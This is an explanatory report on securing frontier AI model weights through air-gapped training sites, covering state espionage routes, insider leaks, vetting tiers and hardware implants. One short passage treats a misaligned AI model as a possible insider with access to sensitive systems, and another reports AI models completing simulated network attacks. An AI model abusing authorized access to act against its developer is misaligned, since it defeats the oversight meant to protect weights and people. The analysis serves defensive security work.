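The threat of sabotage could also discourage states from racing for dominance. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a theory of deterrence modeled partly on nuclear strategy. Its supporters call for data centers far from cities and enough transparency that rivals do not misread each other's intentions. They still want to keep dangerous models from terrorists, so they have reason to protect weights. But a highly secretive national project could alarm rivals and make this deterrence less stable.

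### US policy by December 2026

There appears to be no public federal requirement to isolate frontier training. The June 2026 memorandum comes closest to the proposals. It calls for a roadmap that includes "advanced AI computing facilities with the appropriate high security requirements", but these are meant to give military and intelligence agencies enough computing power. The public text does not mention air gaps or a single national project, though it provides for a classified annex whose contents are unknown.

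GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) correctly described the memorandum as directing agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers, but the White House text limits the partnerships to willing companies. It also directs agencies to buy models from several suppliers and criticizes earlier dependence on single vendors, which does not fit well with merging the industry into one project. In an executive order published in the Federal Register (2026) the same month, the administration likewise promises to work with the private sector to protect American technology from theft.

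Later steps were limited to voluntary cooperation. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the agreement six AI companies signed in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. In October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a task force that will consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, and public interest and religious groups. Putting an intelligence chief in charge could bring more attention to espionage, but consulting these groups falls far short of building the isolated facilities that Aschenbrenner, Nevo, and Harris and Harris want.

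## How states steal: remote intrusion, close access and human sources

An isolated facility is worth building only if it closes a route that foreign intelligence services depend on. These services steal data from computers in three main ways. An air gap directly blocks only the first, remote intrusion, in which hackers break in over a network, usually from their own country. In close access, officers travel to the target and use equipment nearby, for example to break into its Wi-Fi. In human-source operations, the service recruits, tricks or pressures someone who already has access, or gets its own agent hired.

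### Remote intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China got into the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The official account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft's mail servers admit any software that presents a valid token, a short piece of data signed with one of Microsoft's secret keys. The hackers had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had planned to retire in March 2021. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made it work for business and government mailboxes too, so the hackers could make their own tokens and open almost any mailbox on the service. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

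This case only partly supports premise 2, that a connected system cannot keep capable states out. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that other cloud providers had security controls Microsoft lacked. But Microsoft, one of the world's largest technology companies, missed the theft. The State Department detected it with a custom alert that relied on logs Microsoft sold as a premium service. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, but by March 2024 it still did not know how or when the hackers got the key. The victims could have done little to prevent the theft, because the mistakes were their supplier's. A developer that rents its data centers from a cloud company takes on a similar risk.

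In the second case, Chinese state hackers, often called Salt Typhoon, ran a long campaign against telecommunications companies. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, warned that the hackers were breaking into the companies' large routers and altering the routers' software to stay hidden. An FBI official said they had targeted more than 600 organizations in 80 countries, according to Briefly's *China's Salt Typhoon gang still present in critical networks*. Yet the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint cyber security advisory on worldwide network compromises* reports that the hackers relied mainly on publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. Ordinary maintenance would probably have stopped much of the campaign.

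Both cases show that large companies with connected systems often fail to keep states out. A developer with a few tightly controlled connections could do better than a global email service. The claim that every connected system must fail depends mostly on what RAND's experts believe about OC5 operations, rather than on these cases.

Remote intrusion suits stealing weights because it can move large amounts of data. In August 2006, Chinese hackers downloaded 10 to 20 terabytes from the US Defense Department's unclassified network, according to a list of espionage cases by the Washington think tank CSIS. That is 2.5 to 5 times the example model's full 4 terabytes of weights. Remote hackers also face little personal risk. When US prosecutors charged members of a Chinese military hacking unit in 2014, the officers could avoid arrest by staying in China.

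### Close access

The best-documented close-access operations are those of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. In the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, prosecutors accused seven officers of hacking anti-doping agencies and other organizations between 2014 and 2018. Two of them allegedly went to Lausanne in September 2016, broke into the Wi-Fi of a hotel hosting an anti-doping conference, and used it to get into a senior Canadian official's laptop. Other members of the group then allegedly used the official's stolen login to enter the network of the official's agency in Canada.

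In April 2018, four officers traveling on diplomatic passports parked a rental car next to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with Wi-Fi hacking equipment in the trunk. The organization was investigating the poisoning of a former GRU officer in the UK. Dutch military intelligence interrupted the operation, and the team abandoned the equipment. The Netherlands immediately expelled all four, according to The Times of Israel's *US indicts 7 Russian spies over hacking as West blasts Moscow cybercrimes*. Data on the equipment exposed earlier operations by linking it to the Lausanne hotel and to another hotel in Kuala Lumpur.

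In these operations, the traveling teams mostly obtained network access and passed it to colleagues in Russia, who did the rest remotely. This would not work against a sealed hall with no Wi-Fi or outside connection. A team would have to get inside, plant a device, or pick up the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off, and would then need its own way to get terabytes of data out.

### Human sources

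Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, spent years trying to recruit people in the aviation industry. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, he used false names, front companies and universities to invite engineers to China. While the engineers were at dinner, his colleagues hacked or copied the computers in their hotel rooms.

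In March 2017, an engineer at GE Aviation in Cincinnati was invited to speak at a Chinese university, and two months later the engineer met Xu there. The FBI then took over the engineer's side of the correspondence. Xu asked for design information and received a two-page document that GE had approved. He then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer. In April 2018 he flew to Belgium for a meeting, carrying cash and photographs of the engineer, and was arrested. He had obtained two pages from more than a year of work on this target. He was later sentenced to 20 years in prison.

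Other human sources produce far more. Prosecutors found that Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer charged in 2008, had been acting on Chinese orders since at least 1979. Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden took large volumes of secrets from isolated US government networks. Someone with the right access could carry the example model's weights out on a pocket-sized drive, so how much an insider can take depends mainly on the site's rules and how well staff enforce them.

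A human source can also help a state break in remotely. In 2013, Xu got a recruit at a French engine maker's facility in China to plant malicious software on a visiting colleague's computer, hoping to reach the company's network in France. An air gap around that network would have made this much harder.

The three methods differ roughly as follows.

| | Remote intrusion | Close access | Human sources |
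|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | Low once a state has the tools and staff, since one flaw can open many targets | A trained team, travel and equipment for each site | Often months or years of an officer's time, plus payments |
| Risk to the spy | Low for hackers who stay at home | Arrest or expulsion, and exposure of past operations | Long prison terms for the officer or the source |
| Scale | Hundreds of organizations in one campaign | A few sites at a time | A few people at a time |
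| Data one operation can move | Terabytes, if the connection is fast and nobody notices | Often just logins; bulk theft needs a connection or a drive | Anything from a remembered idea to a full drive |

### What public counts of espionage show

CSIS lists 224 publicly reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. Among those where it could identify the actor and the aim, 46 percent involved hacking, which CSIS calls China's preferred method. Ten percent involved non-Chinese actors, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. The share of cases involving human sources is higher than that, because many of the Chinese citizens on the list were insiders who took documents from their employers. CSIS has no separate category for close access.

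The list shows which methods have worked, but not how often each one succeeds, since nobody knows how many attempts failed or escaped notice. It probably understates the reach of hacking, because one entry from August 2011 covers attacks on 72 organizations, while a typical insider entry covers one person at one company. It may also understate human spying, because a careful source may leave no evidence, while hackers leave traces in computer logs.

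Public cases are also only a small part of the total. In January 2022, FBI Director Christopher Wray said the bureau had more than 2,000 open investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information and technology, a figure the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) repeats in its summary of Chinese threats. Some of those investigations will have found nothing, but they still far outnumber the 224 public cases from more than two decades.

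In *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, Tromblay (2025) calls insiders the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage. This is compatible with the CSIS count, since hacking could produce more cases while insiders do more damage in each. A state needs only one good copy of the weights, so a developer should care more about the route it defends least well than about which route is most common elsewhere.

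### RAND's scores for each route

The 1-to-5 ratings from RAND's experts are rough estimates of the chance that a single operation succeeds. A score of 1 means at most 20 percent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a score of 5 means more than 80 percent. RAND threw out ratings that contradicted known cases, such as a claim that a group of attackers could not do something it had already done.

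| Method | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 5 | 5 |
| Digital access to an air-gapped network | 2 | 4 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 3 | 4 |
| Planting a portable device | 4 | 4 |
| Bribery or willing cooperation | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 3 | 5 |

On these numbers, an air gap helps much more against OC4 than against OC5. A leading state service on an ordinary operation (OC4) has a more than 80 percent chance of finding and using an unknown flaw in a connected company's software, but only a 20 to 40 percent chance of getting into an air-gapped network. For a top-priority operation (OC5), an air gap lowers the chance only from more than 80 percent to between 60 and 80 percent.

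RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained, so these scores are not the odds of stealing a model. RAND also assumed that the target was an average technology company with only SL1 security, plus whatever defense the attack had to overcome. The air-gap score therefore describes an isolated network at an otherwise ordinary company. For bribery and extortion, RAND likewise assumed no special vetting and no rule against working alone. A site that met the rest of the SL5 benchmark should do better on all of these scores. But if a developer disconnected its training and changed nothing else, an OC4 operation would still have a 60 to 80 percent chance of making progress through a bribe.

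Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, crossed an air gap, probably on USB drives, to reach control computers at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, where it damaged centrifuges. A thief, unlike a saboteur, also has to get data out. Premise 3, that disconnection closes the remote route, therefore holds well for the theft of something as large as a model's weights, as long as the computers really are disconnected. It is weaker for sabotage and for small secrets that someone could carry out on a drive or memorize.

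### Substitution

When a defender closes one route, an attacker may switch to another, which is called substitution. Prosecutors described a clear example in the GRU indictment, *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania). The group usually hacked from Russia, but it sent a team to the target's location when it could not capture a login remotely or the login did not give enough access. A state that wanted frontier weights badly enough would presumably do the same, and an air gap would push it toward the developer's employees, buildings and suppliers.

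The main drawback of switching to close access or human sources is that the state gets fewer attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that a state can make 50 remote attempts a year on a developer, each with a 5 percent chance of success, and three close-access or human-source attempts, each with a 10 percent chance. If all the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94 percent. Closing the remote route lowers it to about 27 percent, even though each remaining attempt is twice as likely to succeed as a remote one.

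The gain shrinks quickly if the state tries harder. If it runs ten operations in person instead of three, and better preparation raises each one's chance of success to 20 percent, the chance that at least one succeeds is back up to about 89 percent. An OC5 operation would have the money and staff to do this. An air gap is also worth much less if the state already has a source inside, or if a connected copy of the same weights exists elsewhere.

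How far a state will go depends on what it expects to gain. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. Once someone has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it tends to get cheaper as hardware and methods improve. Making theft more expensive should therefore do more to deter states that want the model only moderately, or that expect to build something similar soon, than states that believe it could decide a military or economic contest.

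Delay can also be valuable in itself. More than a year passed between the first approach to the GE engineer and Xu's planned meeting in Belgium. A frontier model could lose much of its lead over rivals in that time. Delay helps less against a source who stays in place, since someone who can copy one model can probably copy the next.

Remote hacking could still help human spies after a developer isolates its training network. The developer's email, personnel files and expense records would probably remain on connected systems, where a foreign service could learn who works in the sealed hall and who has debts or family abroad. Xu had an agent in Chicago prepare background reports on possible recruits, and a hacked personnel system could supply much of the same information. Isolating the weights therefore gives a developer more reason to protect its staff records, and perhaps to move some of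 them inside the boundary.

### Whether AI has weakened connected systems

AI models can now carry out long attacks with little human help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also solved a range that no earlier model had solved. Two models have since solved the institute's hardest range, which contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). In response, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told all organizations on December 1 that the risks had changed, in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

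Attackers are also using such tools outside the laboratory. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September, often with cheap open models. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses involved were new. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. More attacks now involve AI, but it is less clear how many more succeed because of it.

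Some officials think AI will help attackers more than defenders. The NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so attacks will probably grow while automated defenses struggle to keep up (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). New Zealand's NCSC advises organizations to assume that attackers will get in and to expose fewer systems to the internet.

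Others see a chance for defenders to get ahead. Paul Chichester, the UK agency's director of operations, said government teams were using AI to find flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to uncover, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents but said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run, had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month.

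Both views could be right about different organizations. In a 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not. A frontier developer should be able to keep pace, since it employs skilled engineers and can search its own software with models that most attackers do not have. But it still depends on routers, cloud services and other products it does not control, and the Microsoft case shows how much damage a supplier's mistake can do.

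AI probably changes less for the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop than for weaker groups. In 2024, RAND already gave both OC4 and OC5 operations more than an 80 percent chance of finding and using an unknown flaw, so AI cannot raise that number much. But AI can let weaker groups do what only state services could do before, and let states attack more targets at once. Both changes make removing connections more valuable, though patching quickly and exposing fewer systems may also stop many of the weaker groups. The 2026 evidence therefore strengthens the case for reducing connections more clearly than for removing all of them.

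Isolation also makes it harder to patch software quickly. The UK agency now wants organizations to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies, but staff at an air-gapped site have to check each update and carry it in by hand. If that takes weeks, an attacker who gets malicious software inside on a disk or through an employee could exploit flaws that connected companies have already fixed.

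## Insiders on isolated networks: Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

An air gap does not keep out people who already work behind it. Premise 4 of the argument for isolation is that routes like this are harder for an attacker than hacking, or that the developer can close them by other means. The best public evidence about insiders comes from three large leaks from US government networks that were separate from the public internet. These networks connected many sites, so they resemble the SL5 Network more than a single sealed hall, where fewer people would have access.

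### Chelsea Manning, 2009 to 2010

Manning was an Army intelligence analyst at a base in eastern Baghdad. She worked in a SCIF and used SIPRNet, a Defense Department network for information classified up to "secret". Her job required her to read war reports, but she could also open diplomatic cables and files on Guantanamo detainees through the network. According to The Cairo Review's *The Trial of Chelsea Manning*, thousands of soldiers, officials and contractors could use the database that held the war reports.

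The U.S. Army (2011) charge sheet dates the theft of the Iraq database, which held more than 380,000 records, to about six days around New Year 2010. Manning disclosed 483,562 reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, along with the cables, the detainee files and videos of airstrikes. She reportedly carried data out on CDs that she passed off as music. eWeek's *Army's Lax Security Revealed in Manning Hearing on WikiLeaks Breach* describes analysts there routinely loading music, films and games onto the secure network, so the CDs would not have looked strange. PBS's *Witnesses Testify About WikiLeaks Suspect's Computer Skills* reports testimony that soldiers kept such files on the SCIF's shared drive.

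The Army arrested Manning in May 2010, about five months after she copied the Iraq database, because a former hacker named Adrian Lamo reported what she had told him online. An investigator testified at a hearing that logs on a classified network showed her computer had opened CIA and State Department files (Los Angeles Times, 2011). Nobody acted on this evidence in time. Witnesses also testified that her supervisors had known about her emotional outbursts for months and had let her keep her access.

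In October 2011, after Manning's leak, President Obama ordered every agency that handles classified information to set up an insider threat program. The order did not stop Snowden's leak, which began nine months later.

### Edward Snowden, 2012 to 2013

Snowden worked as a contract systems administrator for the NSA in Hawaii. The fullest official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). Committee staff did not interview Snowden or speak directly to his co-workers, and The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports that he and other critics reject the review's conclusions. The dispute seems to be more about his motives than about how he copied the files. The committee learned about the copying largely from the NSA.

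Snowden took documents from the NSA's internal network and from JWICS, a top-secret network that the intelligence agencies share. Part of his job was to move large numbers of files between servers. On July 12, 2012, he began downloading in bulk with two ordinary programs that the NSA provided for administrators. One of them, wget, also came up in testimony about Manning. He then used his administrator rights to search colleagues' private network drives, and he persuaded several co-workers to give him their login credentials.

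The committee blacked out the details of how Snowden got the files out of the building, but he used removable media and a desktop computer with an unusual setup. When he moved to a new job in March 2013, his new desk didn't have one, so he drove 20 minutes back to his old office after hours to continue copying.

Nobody stopped Snowden for ten months. A fellow administrator noticed that his network drive was much fuller than most and asked why, but Snowden's explanation fitted his job. The NSA's systems did not raise an alert about abnormal traffic, because his legitimate work involved large transfers. In May 2013 he told his supervisor he needed medical leave, then flew to Hong Kong. His employer reported him to NSA security on June 5, the day the first newspaper story appeared.

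The committee estimated that Snowden took 1.5 million documents. It believed that a few fairly simple measures would have stopped him or greatly reduced what he could take. These were automatically detecting bulk downloads, disabling drives and ports for staff who did not need them, and requiring a second person for every transfer to removable media. The committee was judging in hindsight, and an administrator as persistent as Snowden might have found another way. But the measures are cheap compared with building an isolated network.

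The NSA was nonetheless slow to adopt them. It drew up a list of improvements after the leak, but many were unfinished a year later, including some of the simple ones. In August 2016, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency still had not effectively reduced the number of people with administrator rights or permission to transfer data, and that it was not consistently locking its server racks.

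### Jack Teixeira, 2022 to 2023

Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard on Cape Cod. He needed a top-secret clearance and access to JWICS for this work, but he did not need to read the intelligence on the network. He read it anyway and shared it on the chat platform Discord. At first he typed out what he had read. Later he took printed documents home and photographed them. The Daily Beast's *Air Force Punishes 15 Airman in Pentagon Leak Investigation* reports that he photographed hundreds of documents.

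Teixeira leaked intelligence from 2022 until his arrest in April 2023, even though people in his unit knew of up to four incidents of questionable behavior. Supervisors had told him to stop looking at intelligence he did not need, and a colleague later saw him doing it again. The Air Force Inspector General concluded that three people who understood their duty to report could have shortened the leak by several months if they had done so. The inspectors also found that night-shift staff sometimes worked unsupervised for hours and that nobody monitored what they printed.

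Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman* reports that the Air Force relieved the wing's commander and took action against 15 people in all. Teixeira's group also lost its intelligence mission and had not regained it by December 2023, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). Teixeira later pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence.

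### Why monitoring missed them

All three could access far more than their jobs required, and in each case colleagues or supervisors had noticed something odd and either accepted an explanation or did not pursue it. Two had this access because they maintained computers. An isolated training site would also need administrators, and a model's weights would pass through systems they maintain.

Internal monitoring did not expose Manning, Snowden or Teixeira. Their leaks came to light because Manning told a stranger, Snowden went to the press, and Teixeira posted on a chat server. There is no public evidence that a foreign state had recruited any of them beforehand. A recruited spy would have good reason to keep quiet, so these cases may understate how long a careful insider could go on copying data.

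Leaks on this scale are rare, however. Thousands of people could use the same database as Manning, and almost all of them kept its contents secret. A developer that gives only a few dozen people access to its weights has far fewer people who could leak them.

### How documents differ from weights

Teixeira did serious damage with a few hundred classified documents, and even one can be valuable by itself. Someone stealing a model has to take most of the file, or at least the tenth or so that RAND treats as the effective size, because a small piece is close to useless.

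Official accounts give the number of documents but not their size in bytes, so the sizes in this table are rough estimates. They assume 2 kilobytes for each of Manning's war reports and up to 3 megabytes for each of Teixeira's photos. For Snowden, the low figure is based on the committee's remark that the documents, if printed, would make a pile more than three miles high. A three-mile pile would contain about 48 million sheets, or 145 gigabytes of plain text at 3 kilobytes a sheet. The high figure assumes 1 megabyte per document.

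| Leak | Amount | Estimated size | Share of the 1-terabyte example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manning (war reports only) | 483,562 reports | 1 gigabyte | 0.1 percent |
| Snowden | 1.5 million documents | 145 gigabytes to 1.5 terabytes | 15 to 150 percent |
| Teixeira | Hundreds of photos | Under 3 gigabytes | Under 0.3 percent |

Two of the three methods would not work for stealing model weights. Manning would have needed about 1,400 CDs to carry out the compressed example model, and printing it, as Teixeira did with documents, would take around 670 million pages. Only Snowden's method is a concern, because he may have removed as much data as the compressed model contains.

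The size of model weights makes their theft easier to notice, which RAND counts as one reason they are easier to protect than other parts of an AI system. Size is less of a safeguard against an insider like Snowden, whose transfers looked like ordinary work. A training cluster routinely saves checkpoints of several terabytes, and an extra copy made by the person who manages the storage could look just as ordinary.

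A more reliable advantage is that hardly anyone needs to read the weights. Researchers mostly need to run a model or measure it, so a developer can remove most direct access to the weights without stopping the work. An intelligence agency cannot do the same, because its analysts need to read the reports it collects.

### What an outbound cap and a media ban would have stopped

None of the three sent their material out over a network connection, so a cap on outside traffic would not have affected them. An internal cap, like the one between a Weight Enclave and the desks where most people work, would have been more of an obstacle. If the databases had been behind the 50-gigabyte annual cap that RAND suggests for the example model at SL4, Snowden could have copied at most about 42 gigabytes in ten months, less than a third of even the low estimate of what he took. Manning's war reports would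 have passed through in about a week, and Teixeira's documents would have used very little of the cap.

A strictly enforced ban on removable media would probably have stopped Manning and would have forced Snowden to find another method. It would not have stopped Teixeira, because it does not cover paper. Together, the cap and the ban close the obvious routes for stealing weights. The cap makes copying them to a computer at an ordinary desk too slow, and the ban keeps drives away from the machines inside. They do little to protect small secrets or the research know-how that staff carry in their heads, and nothing to stop an insider who wants to damage a model rather than steal it.

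The ban also cannot be total, because the SL5 Standard relies on encrypted drives for transfers that exceed an enclave's cap. Some employees must therefore be allowed to copy weights and carry them out. The NSA calls such employees data transfer agents, and it was still struggling to reduce their number three years after Snowden left. The security of the weights depends on who is given this permission and whether one of them can act alone.

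### Two-person rules and small teams

The usual defense against insiders is to require two people for sensitive work. The SL5 Standard forbids anyone to be in a Red Zone alone and requires two people to approve any sensitive operation on the weights or the keys that protect them. One approver must be a weight custodian from the top vetting tier. Thiergart and colleagues also want the requirement enforced technically, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. The NIST control they build on suggests rotating the pairs, so that two people have less opportunity to conspire.

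A two-person rule would have made all three leaks harder, especially Teixeira's during a quiet night shift. But the rule depends on the second person paying attention. Snowden's co-workers gave him their credentials without realizing what he wanted them for, and a tired colleague may approve a request from someone they trust without checking it. A split key has the same weakness, because the colleague can still agree to use their half.

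RAND's limits on access, such as 20 people who may copy the weights and 50 who may use the isolated room, also reduce the chance that anyone with access becomes a thief. As an illustration, if each person with access independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a thief in a given year, the chance of at least one thief that year would be about 95 percent with 3,000 people, 5 percent with 50 and 2 percent with 20.

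The gain would be smaller against a foreign state, because its recruiters would concentrate on those 20 people. If that attention raised each person's risk to 2 percent, the chance of at least one thief would be about 33 percent. A small group is still easier to watch, and a two-person rule would force the state to recruit or fool a second member.

### The SL5 Standard's vetting tiers

The standard assigns every position in the company to one of five sensitivity levels, based on how much access the job gives to the most capable models and critical systems. Everyone fills in a long background disclosure modeled on the form that US officials complete for a security clearance. The requirements then become stricter with each level.

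| Tier | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Nondisclosure agreement, consent to monitoring, periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| 3 | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Verified interviews with the person and their references, notice of travel, acceptance of two-person approval |
| 5 (weight custodians) | Special rules for custodians, intensive monitoring of their work on restricted systems, restrictions after they leave |

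The company would rescreen people every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest, or sooner if monitoring raised a concern or they moved to a more sensitive job. A team of security, legal and personnel staff could suspend access when warning signs appeared, which Teixeira's unit failed to do. However, such a team can only act on what colleagues report.

The standard also counts a misaligned model as a possible insider. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* likewise argues that AI models fit the definition of an insider because organizations increasingly give them authorized access to sensitive systems.

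Thiergart and colleagues say their tiers come as close to government clearances as is feasible for a private company, but they doubt the tiers are strong enough. A company can use only records it may lawfully see, and it cannot check what intelligence agencies know about an applicant. They also question whether close monitoring of employees is feasible under California and Illinois law, and they have not settled how to screen people who are not US citizens. They think developers may need classified contracts, information sharing with the government or new laws.

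Government vetting would probably catch some people that private vetting misses, but all three leakers held government clearances. The contractor that reinvestigated Snowden in 2011 did not try to verify his time at the CIA or speak to his supervisors there, who had repeatedly reprimanded him. It consulted only his mother and his girlfriend as character references. Even with full government help, a developer would need to assume that someone untrustworthy will eventually pass vetting, and to rely on media controls and two-person rules to limit what that person can take.

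## Hardware and firmware compromised before installation

An attacker who cannot recruit an employee can try to tamper with equipment before the developer installs it. The attacker might add or alter a chip, or change the firmware, which is the built-in software that starts and controls a device. Security engineers call a hidden change of either kind an implant. An air gap does not keep implants out, because the developer's own staff carry the equipment inside. It can only limit what the attacker can do with an implant, to a degree that depends on the attacker's goal.

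### Where an implant could be

A single AI server can contain parts from dozens of vendors, each with its own firmware, according to Eclypsium, a firmware security company. Some of these parts have more direct access to the model weights than others.

| Part | Normal job | What an implant there could help with |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) | Do the training calculations, holding unencrypted weights as they work | Theft, sabotage |
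| Network cards and switches | Move data between servers | Theft, sabotage, shutdown |
| Optical transceivers | Turn electrical signals into light and back | Mostly shutdown |
| Server management controllers | Monitor and control each server | Theft, sabotage, shutdown |
| Power and cooling controls | Keep the site running | Shutdown |

Harris and Harris call management controllers a "soft underbelly" of AI server security. Each is a small separate computer on the server's main board. It keeps running when the server is off, and it can read the firmware that connects the hardware to the operating system. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes 70 percent of the world's chips for these controllers, so a spy inside the company could reach a large share of the industry.

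Much of the other equipment also comes from Asia. Nvidia designs its accelerators in the United States, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Chinese firms make two thirds of the world's optical transceivers, as Stanciuc reported in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (2026). According to the trade publication I-Connect007, the circuit boards in a server with an American label probably come from China or elsewhere in Asia.

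The same is true of electrical equipment. The Daily Beast's *Musk's AI Fortress Hides a Secret That Trump Will Hate* quotes a 2021 warning from the US National Intelligence Council that China was the leading supplier of advanced parts for ultrahigh-voltage grids, including transformers. The industrial computers that run power and cooling systems come from a wider range of suppliers, but Harris and Harris think developers underestimate the risk of attackers getting in through them.

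Many people handle this equipment before it reaches the data hall, including board makers, server assemblers, freight companies, warehouse staff and installers. Nevo wants the Commerce Department to track components from the factory to the data center, including their shipping routes, to find the points where someone could tamper with them. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* makes a similar recommendation and also recommends discouraging developers from buying these components from China. The risk continues after construction because staff must replace failed parts for as long as the site runs.

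### Theft, sabotage and shutdown

To steal the example model, an implant would have to get at least 400 gigabytes out of the building. At a connected site, an altered network card might hide the data in ordinary outgoing traffic. A sealed hall has no outgoing traffic, so the implant would need its own transmitter or a person to collect the data. If a hidden radio could send 1 kilobyte per second, 400 gigabytes would take almost 13 years. To make radio transmission even harder, Thiergart and colleagues require shielded racks for the machines that process the most capable models. The shielding must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of 10 billion.

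A slow transmitter could still leak an encryption key in a fraction of a second. The key would be useful to someone who also had an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a drive staff had carried between sites.

Harris and Harris think the danger could be greater than this, and consider it plausible that some states can extract weights directly from the signals that equipment gives off, such as radio noise or changes in power use. But they redacted the evidence. They do describe a demonstration they watched, in which hackers worked out the architecture of a small model from its hardware's power consumption, but an architecture is a tiny amount of information compared with terabytes of weights.

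For theft, then, premise 4 holds better for implants than for insiders, because an insider can carry out a drive. The main exception is equipment at the boundary, since an outbound cap might not work if an attacker altered the device that enforces it. An implant would also have more opportunities in the SL5 Standard's closed network than in a single sealed hall, because encrypted traffic regularly leaves each building.

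An implant can sabotage a training run without anything leaving the building. It can act at a preset time or when it detects a condition the attacker chose in advance. It might crash the run repeatedly or introduce small errors into the calculations. Errors on one chip can spread to the whole model as the chips exchange results. If engineers notice the problem quickly, they can go back to an earlier checkpoint and lose only some time, but errors too small to notice would end up in the checkpoints as well.

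An air gap makes sabotage a little harder, because the attacker cannot adjust the implant or see whether it is working. The attacker would have to predict the developer's software and hardware months ahead, and AI companies change both often. Subtle sabotage of this kind would probably take an OC5 operation. Stuxnet shows that states will make the effort if they care enough about the target. RAND cites a news report that the operation attacked five suppliers and set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the Iranian plant.

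Shutting a site down takes much less knowledge of AI, because the implant only has to make essential equipment fail, and power and cooling systems work in much the same way whatever the developer is training. The damage could last a long time because, according to Harris and Harris, many critical components are on back-order for years. They also expect China to delay shipments of replacement parts if it thinks the United States is close to a decisive lead. TIME reported this prediction in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. An air gap does almost nothing to prevent this kind of sabotage, and it could slow repairs.

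RAND's benchmark covers only theft, so a developer could meet every SL5 requirement and still not know how well its site would withstand sabotage or a shutdown.

### How strong the public evidence is

The best-documented tampering with computer equipment in transit was by the United States. An internal NSA document from 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign targets, installing implants, and repackaging it for delivery. Photographs showed them opening a Cisco box. The document mentions one implant that contacted the NSA several months after delivery, which it could not have done from a sealed hall. But the case shows that a state can alter equipment without the buyer or the manufacturer noticing, and China and Russia can probably do the same.

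A clear case of physical sabotage occurred in September 2024, when thousands of pagers that Israeli intelligence had sold to Hezbollah through front companies exploded in Lebanon. A pager is much simpler than an AI server, and shielding might have blocked the radio message that set these off. But Hezbollah had strong reasons to check its equipment and still missed the explosives.

The evidence about server management controllers is strong but concerns accidental flaws. In March 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in widely used controller firmware from the company AMI that let attackers take control without a password. They could install malicious software, damage the server or make it restart endlessly. In June, CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers had used. The flaw shows how much power an implant in a controller would have, but it is not evidence that anyone has planted one.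 An air gap helps much more against an accidental flaw than against an implant, because an attacker has to reach the controller over a network to exploit the flaw.

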